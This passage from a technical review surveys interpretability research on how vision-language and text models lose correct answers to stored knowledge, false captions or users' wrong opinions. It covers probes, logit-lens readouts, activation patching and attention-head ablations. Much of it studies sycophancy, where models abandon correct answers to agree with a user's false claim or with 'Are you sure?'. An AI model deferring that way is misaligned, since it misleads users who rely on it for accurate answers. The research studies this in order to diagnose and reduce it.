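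For each layer, the researchers trained a probe that reads the hidden state at the answer position and assigns a probability to each count from 1 to 9. They trained the probes on about 20,000 ordinary photographs per model, using only those the model had counted correctly. They applied the probes to edited pictures for which the model had wrongly given the familiar count. In 49.8% of these errors for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model, the probe at an intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50% before the familiar count overtook it for the remaining layers.

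A layer qualified only if its probe was right on more than 90% of held-out photographs. Without that condition the percentages would mean little, because an unreliable probe often gives a high probability to a wrong number. With 36 layers to search, one such probe might give a high probability to "three" for many ostriches regardless of the picture. Probe accuracy in the 3B model rises sharply only after layer 16, so the condition probably excludes the lower layers.

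The held-out photographs are ordinary ones, like the training photographs, so a probe that is 90% accurate on them may be worse at counting the legs of an edited ostrich. A probe that confuses neighbouring numbers would also sometimes be right by luck when the true count is one away from the familiar count. The matched pairs can be used to check how often the same probes give "three" a probability above 50% for the normal, two-legged ostrich.

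It is also unclear whether the probes learned to read the true count or the model's upcoming answer, because the two were the same number in every training photograph. The probe results support the override view only if the probes learned to read the upcoming answer.

In the remaining errors, 50.2% for the 3B model and 37.5% for the 7B, the true count never passed the threshold at a qualifying layer before the familiar count took over. The model may not have detected the third leg, or its hidden states may contain the count in a form that probes trained on ordinary photographs miss. The true count could also have led the nine options without a majority, at 40% for example. These cases neither support nor refute the override view.

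Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the readable count has anything to do with the reply. Let $s_\ell$ be the probe's logit for the true count minus its logit for the familiar count at layer $\ell$, and let $t$ be the same difference in the model's own final logits. Editing the picture changes both:

$$u_\ell = s_\ell^{\text{edited}} - s_\ell^{\text{normal}}, \qquad M = t^{\text{edited}} - t^{\text{normal}}$$

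If the count in the middle layers affects the reply, pairs with a large $u_\ell$ should also have a large $M$. In the 3B model, $M$ was only 0.12 logits higher for each standard deviation increase in $u_\ell$ in layers 12 to 23, compared with 0.88 logits in layers 24 to 35. The 7B model and LLaVA-1.6 also showed a strong link only in later layers.

They then ran the 3B model on the normal picture, replaced the answer position's hidden state after one layer with the state from the edited picture, and measured how far the final logits moved towards the edited count. Replacing the state after layer 26 moved them by 0.07, after layer 27 by 0.22, and after the last layer by 0.30. (Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 27 is the 28th of 36.) Almost all of the increase from layer 26 to layer 27 came from layer 27's attention step. Most of the edit's effect on the reply therefore reaches the answer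 position about three quarters of the way through the model, although probes can often read the true count there earlier.

Even the full effect, a shift of 0.30 logits, multiplies the odds of the edited count against the familiar one by only 1.35. Both tests compare two pictures, so a late push towards "two" that is equally strong for both would cancel out. Late layers could therefore still be suppressing the true count. But what the probe reads in the middle layers seems to contribute little to the reply, so it looks more like information the model barely uses than an answer the model was about to give.

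In a cruder experiment, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 3B model on VLMBias pairs, which raised its accuracy on the tested questions from 11.6% to 65.2%. They transplanted the fine-tuned layers into the original model, starting with the last. Five layers were enough to correct some answers, but the largest gain came when the transplant grew to between 14 and 20 layers. If the last few layers had only been discarding correct answers already formed earlier, replacing those few should have corrected more answers. But the fine-tuned model had also learned to write out its reasoning before answering, so this experiment doesn't isolate a single pass through the layers.

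### The Watanabe illusion

A single picture produced what looks like a very clear override. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues showed models a short sloping line inside a circle, with a column of 11 dots at the right edge of the picture. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. People usually choose a lower one. Counting from the top, 131 volunteers answered 4.65 on average, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 5.22.

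None of the models the researchers asked could name the illusion. The researchers suggest that models learn the bias from the way people describe pictures in general, which makes this a loose case of stored knowledge.

They wrote the start of the model's reply and used the logit lens to track the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 through its 64 layers. After "The line would hit the", the correct digit, "1", became the most probable around layers 35 to 45, peaking at roughly 0.40 to 0.50. By the last layer it had fallen to 0.04, and "5" was the most probable at 0.29. "The line would hit dot number" gave a similar result. After "The topmost dot is the", however, "1" remained the most probable and ended at 0.94. They conclude that late layers overwrite the correct answer only when the wording calls for a visual judgement.

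All ten trials for each wording used the same picture, so they are repeated readings of one case. The choice of picture is a bigger problem, because the correct answer is "1", a very common digit, and Gupta and colleagues found that early layers of text models favour common tokens. "1" might therefore have led in the middle layers wherever the line pointed. Its persistence after "The topmost dot is the" is weak evidence, because the word "topmost" reveals the answer without the picture.

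Watanabe and colleagues recommend placing the correct dot mid-column in future tests. If the line pointed to dot 7 and "7" ranked first in the middle layers, word frequency would be a poor explanation.

They also trained probes on the image encoder's output. The probes found the correct dot with an average error of 0.71 dots, while the model's replies were off by 4.2 to 5.6. But the probes were trained with the correct dot as the label, so they could have learned to extend the line themselves. The encoder clearly preserves the line's angle, but it is less certain that the language model ever computes the correct dot from it.

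Asking the model to ignore prior knowledge moved its average answer only from 5.45 to 5.20, but stating the correct answer in the prompt moved it to 1.35. A specific statement can evidently overcome this bias when a general instruction cannot. This is another reason to study claims and stored knowledge separately.

### Stored knowledge first, then the image

When a picture shows a familiar object in an altered colour, the model usually favours the answer from stored knowledge first and the image-correct answer in later layers, which is the reverse of an override. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tracked both answers through the layers of three models. They built Visual CounterFact, a set of pictures of familiar objects with altered colours or sizes, such as a blue strawberry or a fly bigger than a strawberry.

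When the models were shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour most strawberries are, "red" rose in the middle-to-late layers and "blue" overtook it near the end. Here the late change was the mistake, because the question was about strawberries in general. When the question was about "this" strawberry, "blue" was well ahead by the middle layers and rarely lost its lead. The three models named the altered colour correctly 82% to 84% of the time.

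The lead could also change more than once. With the question about "most" objects, the lead changed at least once for 58% of the recoloured pictures in LLaVA-NeXT (another name for LLaVA-1.6). Those pictures averaged 1.24 changes towards the image colour and 0.79 away from it. In Janus-Pro, the lead changed for only 11% of pictures, more often away from the image colour than towards it.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, took 493 colour items and 727 size items from the same dataset and tested ten models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They asked plain questions such as "What color is the banana?" and applied the logit lens at the answer position. A colour word can correspond to several tokens, so at each layer they scored a colour by its best-scoring form:

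$$z_\ell(\text{blue}) = \max_{w \in T_{\text{blue}}} \big[W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{\ell})\big]_w$$

The set $T_{\text{blue}}$ has six variants: the word in lower case, capitalised and in upper case, two forms that begin with a space, and pieces of the colour's hexadecimal code where the vocabulary has them. In BLIP-2, an older model, tracking six variants instead of one changed the image colour's average rank in the vocabulary from 170 to 2.8.

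The researchers define the crossover as the first layer at which the image colour overtakes the stored colour and stays ahead at the next layer. Its average position ranged from 36% to 71% of the model's depth. At the last layer, the image colour was ahead of the stored colour on 58% of items in InternVL2-8B, the lowest figure, and on 96% in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL-72B. The size results are less reliable. When the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of bigger, only about half of the results agreed with the originals, so the models may partly have been reacting to a keyword.

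In this crossover, "yellow" leads at first and "blue" overtakes it, which is the reverse of a late-layer override. The early lead for "yellow" is unsurprising, because the question contains the word "banana" and the colour in the picture may not yet have reached the answer position. On most items, the later layers correct an early answer based on stored knowledge.

The "arbitration failure" in the title refers to items where "yellow" still wins at the last layer. These failures are overrides only if "blue" led at an earlier layer and then fell behind. The average crossover doesn't show how often that happened, and in some failures "blue" may never have led.

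The colour and counting results are compatible, because models nearly always answer from stored knowledge when the number of legs in an image has been edited, but much less often when fruit has been recoloured. The answer a model gives must be ahead by the last layer, so late layers will seem to favour stored knowledge for counting and the image for colour.

### Colours that a model encodes but does not report

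Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that the models encode the colour equally well whether or not they report it. They compared the hidden states for the blue banana with those for the yellow one, at a layer three quarters of the way to the crossover. The average distance between the two was similar in successes and failures, and the ratio of the two averages was between 0.81 and 1.20 in all ten models. They also trained linear probes on seven of the models. The probes already had an AUC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the layers, and they were about as confident on failures as on successes.

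However, many of the "failures" were probably correct answers. The researchers sorted items by which of the two colours had the higher logit at the last layer, and by that measure InternVL2-8B failed on 212 of 493 items. But when they scored its replies on 293 of the 493 items in a later experiment, it named the image colour 83.6% of the time. At that rate it would have made only about 80 errors on the full set, so more than half of the 212 failures would have been correct answers. This would explain why the two groups look alike.

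The low ranks of the colour words probably explain the mismatch. In InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-NeXT, the image colour ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary at the last layer. The reply would start with some other word, and the order of two colours so far down the list poorly predicts which one the model would eventually name.

The distance measure also picks up every difference between the two pictures, not only colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues concede that probes trained on specific colour labels would be a more targeted test.

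Better evidence that models encode more than their answers reflect comes from ordinary photographs. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers about the colour, material or shape of an object. They applied the model's output step to the image tokens that cover the object and checked whether the correct word ranked above its competitors across the layers. They then used a classifier trained on these rankings to detect evidence for the correct answer. They estimate that this evidence was present in 84.4% of errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their lower bounds, which allow for classifier mistakes, are 77.5% and 61.0%.

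These percentages are higher than those of Zhou and colleagues, but they measure something weaker, because a colour can be readable in the image tokens without the model having formed it as an answer. The information still seems to be usable. When the researchers increased attention to the object's region, they corrected errors twice as often when the evidence was readable as when it was not.

### What patching near the crossover shows

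Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the layers near the crossover cause the answer. They ran a model on the blue banana, replaced hidden states at one layer with those from the yellow banana, and checked whether the reply changed from "blue" to "yellow". In the examples they show, they patched a layer just below the average crossover, such as layer 12 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose average crossover was at 13.5. The table gives the percentage of replies that changed from the image colour to the usual colour, out of 100 items per model.

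| Model | All tokens replaced | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

The method nearly guarantees the results for all tokens. Each layer computes its output from the hidden states of the layer below. If all of those states come from the yellow banana picture, the remaining layers compute what they would for that picture, and the model starts its reply the same way. This would be true at any layer, so the 60% to 84% is not evidence that the crossover layer is special.

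The size of the effect fits this explanation. Among items where the model had originally named the image colour, 79% to 94% of replies changed. For comparison, the three models that Golovanevsky and colleagues tested named the colour of unedited objects correctly 82% to 87% of the time. "Yellow" is also the correct colour of the banana that supplied the new states, so the changed replies don't show that stored knowledge overrode the image. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found no changes in the other direction and interpret this as one-way causation, but states from a yellow banana would be unlikely to make a model say "blue".

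In seven of the nine models, replacing only the image tokens had almost the same effect as replacing everything, so at that depth the later layers still depend on the image tokens for the colour. The smaller effect in Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B suggests that some of the colour information had already moved into the text tokens. Replacing only the text tokens had almost no effect, but this doesn't prove that colour never travels through them, because later layers can read it again from the unchanged image tokens.

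Replacing the state at only the answer position switched between 0% and 1% of replies to the usual colour. Just below the crossover, that state evidently does not yet determine which colour the model will name. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that patching the last token fails in vision-language models, but more likely they patched too low. When Zhou and colleagues patched the same position at every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, most of the effect appeared in the upper quarter of the layers. If these models do override an answer, that answer probably forms in later layers than Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched.

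Their attempts to correct the model also worked better in earlier layers. They computed the average difference between hidden states for recoloured and normal pictures and added it at every token. In InternVL2-8B this raised accuracy by 3.4 points at layer 3 and by 0.3 points at the crossover. They measured these gains only on recoloured pictures, where a general push towards unusual colours would help, so whether it lowers accuracy on normal pictures is unknown.

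### Vision as the default

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) also patched the answer position, but at every layer, and found large effects. They used the recoloured pictures from Visual CounterFact and changed the question instead of the image. One version asked what colour the strawberry is "here", and the other asked what colour a strawberry is "usually". For each of five models, they kept only the items on which it answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 items per model.

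They then moved the hidden state at the answer position from one run to the other. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, moving a state from the "here" run changed half of the "usually" answers from layer 18 onwards. Moving a state the other way changed half of the "here" answers only at layer 21. The "here" state reached this level at an earlier layer in all five models, with a gap of up to 19 layers.

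Lietzow and colleagues next identified between 8 and 24 attention heads per model that accounted for most of the difference, mainly in the upper half of the model. Switching these heads off at the answer position changed 68% to 96% of the "usually" answers, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the "here" answers. They conclude that models answer from the picture by default and depend on these heads to produce the stored answer. The same asymmetry appeared in a small follow-up with other kinds of odd pictures, such as a snowplow clearing sand.

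This is causal evidence for something close to an override. If the model answers "blue" once a few late heads are turned off, it had access to the image colour and those heads were displacing it. But the question asked for the usual colour, so displacing the image colour was correct. The result shows that late layers can replace an image answer when the question requires it, which is different from replacing one by mistake.

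The heads may also be responding to the wording. Without them, the model might treat a question about strawberries in general as a question about the one in the picture. A patched state from the "here" run could also contain only the request to look at the picture, and later layers would then retrieve "blue" from the image tokens. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast does not separate the two explanations. As a check, they kept the question fixed, swapped the picture and selected heads again. Switching off this second set changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the image answers, depending on the model. Reporting the picture therefore also relies on particular heads in some models, so calling it the "default" is a little too strong.

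Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* that two models usually favoured the answer shown in the picture, even when the text suggested the stored answer. They gave LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma3-12B the start of a sentence, such as "The wolf is howling at the", with a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. Both models favoured "moon" without the picture and "sun" with it. Across more than 430 such pairs of sentence and picture, LLaVA-NeXT favoured the stored answer over the image answer in only 27% of cases, and Gemma3 in 24%.

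Ortu and colleagues applied the output step separately to what the attention steps and the feed-forward networks add. In LLaVA-NeXT, attention tended to favour the image answer, most strongly in the last four layers. The feed-forward networks tended to favour the stored answer, most strongly in the last layer. The reply therefore depends on the balance between these opposing effects in the late layers. They shifted this balance by changing how strongly 40 selected heads attended to the image or the text. The share of stored answers in LLaVA-NeXT rose to 74% or fell to 16%, depending on the direction of the change.

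*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar conflict in newer models, including Qwen3-VL and two versions of InternVL3. In four of the five models tested, when an error followed language priors, the layers' contributions shifted towards the wrong word. Sorting answers into right and wrong produces some of that shift by itself, as it did in Conflict-VQA.

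False claims may not work in the same way, given the division of labour that Ortu and colleagues found. Halawi and colleagues found that late attention heads in GPT-J contributed much more to the harm from false examples than late feed-forward networks did. If stored answers come mainly from feed-forward networks and claimed answers mainly from attention to the prompt, a repair for one might not help with the other. The evidence for this contrast is mixed, because the heads that Lietzow and colleagues identified mattered more for stored answers than the feed-forward networks did. A direct test would show a model a blue banana while the user calls it green. The image would then support "blue", stored knowledge "yellow" and the claim "green". Switching off the late heads one group at a time would show which groups contribute to each answer.

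## The view that the claim stops the correct answer from forming

On this view, the false claim takes effect before the model has formed any answer. "Blue," the claimed answer, becomes more likely in the layers where "red," the correct answer, otherwise would. "Red" never leads at any layer, so the late layers have no correct answer to override. A fix would have to weaken the claim's effect in earlier layers.

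The closest evidence comes from text-only models that answer exam questions after a user states an opinion. Their correct answers come from stored knowledge rather than a picture, so the results can only suggest what happens with the red car.

### A correct answer that never takes a strong lead

Wang and colleagues, whose seven models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, took their questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. In two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they followed the four options through the layers with the logit lens. At each layer they rescaled the options' logits into a decision score. If $l_x$ is the logit of option $x$, and $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four, the score is

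$$D(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}}}$$

The researchers also add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Suppose the options for the car are red, blue, green and white, with logits of 11, 12, 8 and 9. "Blue" scores 1, "red" 0.75, "white" 0.25 and "green" 0. Logits of 10.3, 10.4, 10.0 and 10.1 would give the same scores, so the measure reflects the options' ranking and relative spacing, but not the size of the differences between their logits.

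In roughly the first ten layers of Llama, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer was strongly favoured, with or without an opinion. The curves separated between layers 16 and 19. The correct answer took a clear lead without an opinion, but with one, the user's answer took the lead and dominated from about layer 19, and the correct answer did not build a strong lead at any layer.

The title, *When Truth Is Overridden*, therefore fits this result poorly. Wang and colleagues conclude that opinions prevent a preference for the correct answer from emerging, which describes their curves better than the "structural override" they also write about.

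These averages, like those for Conflict-VQA, could hide some individual overrides. They could also include questions that the models could not answer even without the false claim. The no-opinion runs make this less of a concern, because their averages showed a clear lead for the correct answer.

The patching experiment doesn't show when the opinion takes effect. It swapped hidden states between runs with and without the opinion, at the layer where the readouts differed most (layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen). Moving the no-opinion state into the opinion run reduced agreement in Llama by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, and a swap that late transfers the answer itself, however the model arrived at it.

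Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern with a tuned lens. In Qwen2.5-7B, neither answer was clearly ahead in the early layers, and the suggested answer was ahead by the last layer.

### Separating the opinion from the answer

A lens shows when an answer becomes readable, but the opinion may start to affect the model before then. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues looked for this earlier effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using three versions of each science question.

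The plain prompt contains only the question and its options. In the example, the model correctly chooses (D), helium. The deceptive prompt adds the user's opinion that the answer is (B), hydrogen, and the model switches to (B). The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but swaps the letters of the two options, so helium is now (B), and the model correctly answers (B). All three prompts end with the opening words of the reply, so the next token is the letter.

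The experiment needs the label swap as a control. If moving a hidden state from the plain run into the deceptive run returns the reply to (D), that state might have carried the letter (D), or it might only have lacked the user's opinion. The label-swapped run has no opinion to remove, so a patch can work there only if the state carries the answer. If the patch works at a layer in the deceptive run but not in the label-swapped run, that layer must carry the opinion before it has become an answer.

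They patched the answer position one layer at a time. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the answer that replaced it. The effect of a patch at layer $\ell$ is

$$\bar\Delta(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

where the target is the deceptive or label-swapped run that receives the patch. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. If $\Delta$ is +4 in the plain run, −2 in the deceptive run and +1 after the patch, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5.

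In Llama, patches into the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large one from layer 17. Patches into the deceptive run began to work at about layer 12. So for roughly five layers, the answer position already carries information that pushes the model towards the user's answer, although no answer is readable there. The logit lens result is also consistent with the later boundary, since at layer 16 of the plain run the correct option had 23% of the probability shared among the four letters, slightly below chance.

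The result applies only to questions on which the model gave in. Chen and colleagues kept questions that the model answered correctly under every swap of letters or contents, and on which at least one wrong opinion changed its answer. In Llama, these were 32.8% of the questions it reliably knew. Requiring correct answers under every swap makes it unlikely that the model had been guessing.

### The heads that carry an opinion

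Chen and colleagues then patched individual attention heads. Some heads before layer 17, which they call opinion heads, affected the answer only when the prompt contained an opinion. The important heads from layer 17 onwards affected the answer in both the deceptive and the label-swapped runs, and appear to retrieve answers in general.

Probes supported this division. A probe on the output of the opinion heads in a deceptive run could read the user's answer well but not the correct one. A probe on the output of the retrieval heads could read the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the deceptive run. In the deceptive run, the heads that would have retrieved "helium" seem to retrieve "hydrogen" instead.

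When the researchers replaced the outputs of Llama's four strongest opinion heads with those from the plain run, agreement fell from 100% (by selection) to 13.5%. The opinion was spread over more heads in Mistral and Gemma, where replacing ten reduced agreement to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively. Ablating (completely switching off) a single head in Llama raised accuracy under false opinions by up to 44 percentage points and reduced accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6. Ablating a small group removed most of the agreement with little loss of accuracy on plain prompts.

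These interventions show that the early heads matter, but they don't by themselves rule out an override. If an opinion caused late layers to discard a correct answer, removing the opinion early would prevent that too. The better evidence against an override is that the lens found no lead for the correct answer in deceptive runs and that the retrieval heads carried the user's answer. But the probes read the outputs of separate heads and not the whole hidden state, so the correct answer could have been present in a form that neither method detected.

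### Why the logit lens misses the earlier stage

The opinion heads seem to carry a reference to the user's answer rather than the answer itself. Chen and colleagues tested this by moving a head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one. Moving a retrieval head's output made the first question's wrong answer more probable in the second prompt. Moving an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect. One would expect this if the output meant something like "the option the user named", because the user named a different option in the second prompt.

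For the car, such a reference would be "the colour the user mentioned". The logit lens compares the hidden state with the output directions for particular words. If $w_{\text{red}}$ and $w_{\text{blue}}$ are the rows of the output matrix for the two colours, the gap that the lens reports is

$$(w_{\text{red}} - w_{\text{blue}}) \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h^{\ell})$$

Suppose the opinion heads add to the hidden state a vector $v$ that is at right angles to $w_{\text{red}} - w_{\text{blue}}$. However large $v$ is, it adds nothing to this gap. Normalisation may rescale the gap but cannot reverse it. However, attention heads in later layers multiply the hidden state by their own matrices and may respond strongly to $v$. The lens can therefore show a tie at a layer where the outcome is already largely settled.

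This also affects a second result from Wang and colleagues. They found almost no difference between readouts with and without an opinion until the late layers, and they interpret this as a late change in the model's internal representations. But they computed the difference from logit-lens probabilities, and a reference of the kind Chen and colleagues describe could have been in the hidden states much earlier without affecting those probabilities.

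Copying a word from the prompt doesn't fully explain what the opinion heads do. In one version, the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" without naming it, and eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as before. The same number matched when the questions had free-form answers instead of lettered options.

### "Are you sure?"

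The exception is when the user expresses doubt without proposing an answer. The model first answers correctly, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then changes its answer.

When the user expressed doubt, only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user named an answer, and the correlation between the heads' effects in the two settings was 0.27. Some heads contributed to the reversal when the user expressed doubt but worked against it when the user named an answer. A probe could read the original correct answer from several of these heads after the user's objection. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress that answer, which lets another take its place.

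This is closer to an override, because the model has a correct answer and something in it acts against that answer. But the heads lie before the layer where answers become readable, so this isn't a late-layer override, and a logit lens might never show the correct answer ahead. The heads could also have picked up that answer from the model's first reply.

The finding is based on fewer models than the rest of the paper. Doubt alone changed Llama's answer on 38.6% of the questions it could answer correctly, Mistral's on 10.7% and Gemma's on 0.8%. That left 12 usable examples for Gemma, too few to analyse.

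### What this predicts for pictures

If vision-language models work in the same way, a claim made before the answer and doubt expressed after it should have different effects inside the model. When the user says "The car is blue" about a red car and then asks for its colour, "red" and "blue" should stay about equally likely across the layers until "blue" becomes more likely. When the model has answered "red" and the user asks "Are you sure?", probes should detect "red" in the outputs of attention heads that make the model less likely to repeat that answer.

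Timing is only part of the difference. Chen and colleagues also tested a case in which the user rejected the model's correct first answer and named a wrong one. Eight of the top ten early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion at the start. "No, it's blue" should therefore resemble the original false claim more than "Are you sure?", even though it comes after the model's answer. A test of this should use questions with several possible answers, because on a yes/no question any doubt about "yes" implies "no".

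Li, Cheng and colleagues found evidence against this prediction. On average, the image-correct answer was ahead in the middle layers, even though the false passage came before any answer. Either pictures differ from remembered facts in this respect, or something else, such as word frequency, caused the early lead.

A false claim may influence the answer before the picture does. The opinion takes effect about three eighths of the way up Llama, while in LLaVA models the details of a picture reach the answer position only in the higher layers. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) found that this kind of delay can matter when the prompt contradicts something a model learned in training. Models tended to accept the new information about entities named in text but to keep the learned fact about entities shown in images. The researchers attribute this to the extra processing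 that images need, which leaves the model too little time to suppress its usual recall. That conflict differs from one between a picture and a false claim, but it is plausible that information about a car's colour would also arrive too late to easily displace a claim that is already influencing the answer.

### False counts in the prompt

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the closest multimodal counterpart to the opinion heads. The researchers asked three models to describe, for example, "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three, using only pictures that the model had counted correctly when asked directly. They then looked for attention heads whose removal would make the model give the true count. They ablated the best three in Qwen2-VL and the best ten in each of the other models, replacing each head's output with its average instead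 of zero. The table gives the percentage of replies with each count.

| Model | False count, before | False count, after | True count, before | True count, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6 | 1.4 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 70.9 |

Removing random heads from the same layers changed little. The important heads were all in early and middle layers, and seven of LLaVA-OneVision's ten were in the very first. Ablating the important heads also reduced the copying of false colours, by up to 94%. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share a language model but process images differently, and half of their top ten heads were identical. This suggests that the effect comes from the language model, as one would expect if it works like the opinion heads in text-only models.

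This fits the view that a claim acts early, but the first layer may be too early to reveal much. Heads there work on barely processed words, so removing them might be like blurring the word "four" in the prompt. After the ablation, the models could still repeat a sentence, so they could read and copy ordinary text, but that sentence contained no number. An early ablation would also restore the true count if the false one normally overrode it later. Testing whether the false count stops the true one from forming or overrides it later would require following both counts through the layers with the heads intact.

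### Detecting a conflict and resolving it

A model could still encode that the car is red even if the claim stops "red" from becoming its answer. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) tested four models on pictures with false captions, such as a dog labelled "A photo of a cat", and asked about either the picture or the caption.

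They trained probes to read the picture's true label and the caption's false one from the hidden states. Beyond the early layers, both probes were highly accurate in all four models, whichever source the question asked about. Another probe, which detected whether the picture and caption matched, was most accurate in later layers. The models therefore seem to encode the two sources first and the mismatch between them afterwards.

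These accuracies are for Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. With false captions present, Qwen2.5-VL named the picture's content correctly on 91.7% of those items, compared with 31.4% on CIFAR-100, another image set. Because the model rarely failed on Pascal VOC, the probe results are weak evidence about what it encodes when it fails.

Hua and colleagues used a different measurement that does cover the failures. They grouped the hidden states by similarity, without labels, and checked whether the groups matched the pictures or the captions. On Pascal VOC, the groups matched whichever source the question asked about. On CIFAR-100, they matched the captions better even when the question was about the picture. If a late override had caused these failures, the picture should have been more prominent at first and the caption only later. The method measures how prominent each source is,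 not which answer the model favours, but the result fits early interference by the caption better than a late override.

Across models and datasets, the relative prominence of the two sources at the last layer correlated with accuracy at 0.94. Much of that correlation may come from the method itself. The model computes its answer from the last layer, so inputs that lead to the same answer should have similar states there.

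The picture's content also remained usable. The researchers found an attention head in layer 13 of Qwen2.5-VL's 28 layers that favours captions, and one in layer 19 that favours images. Multiplying the output of the image-favouring head by ten raised accuracy about pictures on CIFAR-10, a related image set, from 34.5% to 47.5%. It also cut accuracy about captions on Pascal VOC by 31 points, so it shifted the balance towards images but did not make the model better at using the source the user asked about.

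Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models*, used an example much closer to the red car. They made 5,600 small images of plain coloured shapes and gave each a caption with the wrong colour, such as a blue circle captioned as red. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a probe at the last token could detect from layer 10 onwards whether the caption contradicted the image. They tested the probe on colours not included in its training and added harmless captions that mentioned a second colour, so it couldn't succeed by detecting particular words.

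They also measured how much attention the final token paid to the colour word in the caption. This attention differed between conflicting and consistent inputs at earlier layers than it did between runs in which the model followed the caption and runs in which it followed the image. Both differences were mostly above layer 15. The model thus seems to detect the conflict before resolving it, and it can detect a conflict and still give either answer. The conflict signal was strongest when the model was undecided between the two colours.

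A model needs some information about the true colour to detect this conflict, so the caption cannot have blocked that information completely. But the model may compare the caption with the image at the caption's tokens and pass only the result to the answer position. It would then detect the mismatch without ever favouring the true colour as its answer.

Nguyen and colleagues note that their evidence is only correlational. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) tests for causal effects using path patching, a form of activation patching that traces one component's effect along chosen routes through the model. The paper distinguishes attention heads that push the model towards a false statement in the text from heads that counteract this push, which suggests that the answer depends on the balance between the two groups.

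### Early commitment in one model

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* reports results on both sides of this dispute. When text contradicted an image, LLaVA-1.6 followed the image only 9.2% of the time. The logit lens showed that the model's answer became fixed in the middle layers, as one would expect if the text had determined it early. Yet Li, Cheng and colleagues found their clearest late override in the same model. The two experiments used different datasets, so the kind of image or text may affect where the answer becomes fixed.

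In Qwen2.5-VL, the lens showed a sharp flip in the late layers. This flip was not necessarily towards the false text, as an override would be, because the model followed the image 80.7% of the time.

The word "override" can also cover more than discarding an answer. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cases where a model encodes the relevant visual signal but something else outweighs it, and classifies agreement with false claims about videos this way. Under an assertive false claim, a model's output probabilities were almost the same whether it received the real video or random noise. Attention to the video also fell, especially in the late layers of instruction-tuned models. These results are compatible with the claim preventing the correct answer from forming, because a model that stops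 using the video may never have formed it.

### When the model reasons in writing

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word takes a separate pass through the layers, and the model can draw on everything it has written so far. By the time it answers, it may already have written that the car is blue. A lens at the answer position could then find "blue" ahead from the early layers on, and any reversal would have happened several sentences earlier.

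Feng and colleagues followed this process in three text-only models. On questions that the models otherwise answered correctly, written reasoning lowered agreement with a user's wrong suggestion from 38.3% to 8.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 50.5% to 25.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, agreement rose from 8.1% to 17.2%.

They divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal segments and applied the tuned lens after each, comparing the answer that the model gave without a suggestion with the one the user suggested. They sorted the examples into four types by the model's answers with and without reasoning:

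- The model agreed with the user both times. Its preference for the user's answer strengthened as it wrote.
- It agreed only without reasoning. Its preference started with the user's answer and moved away.
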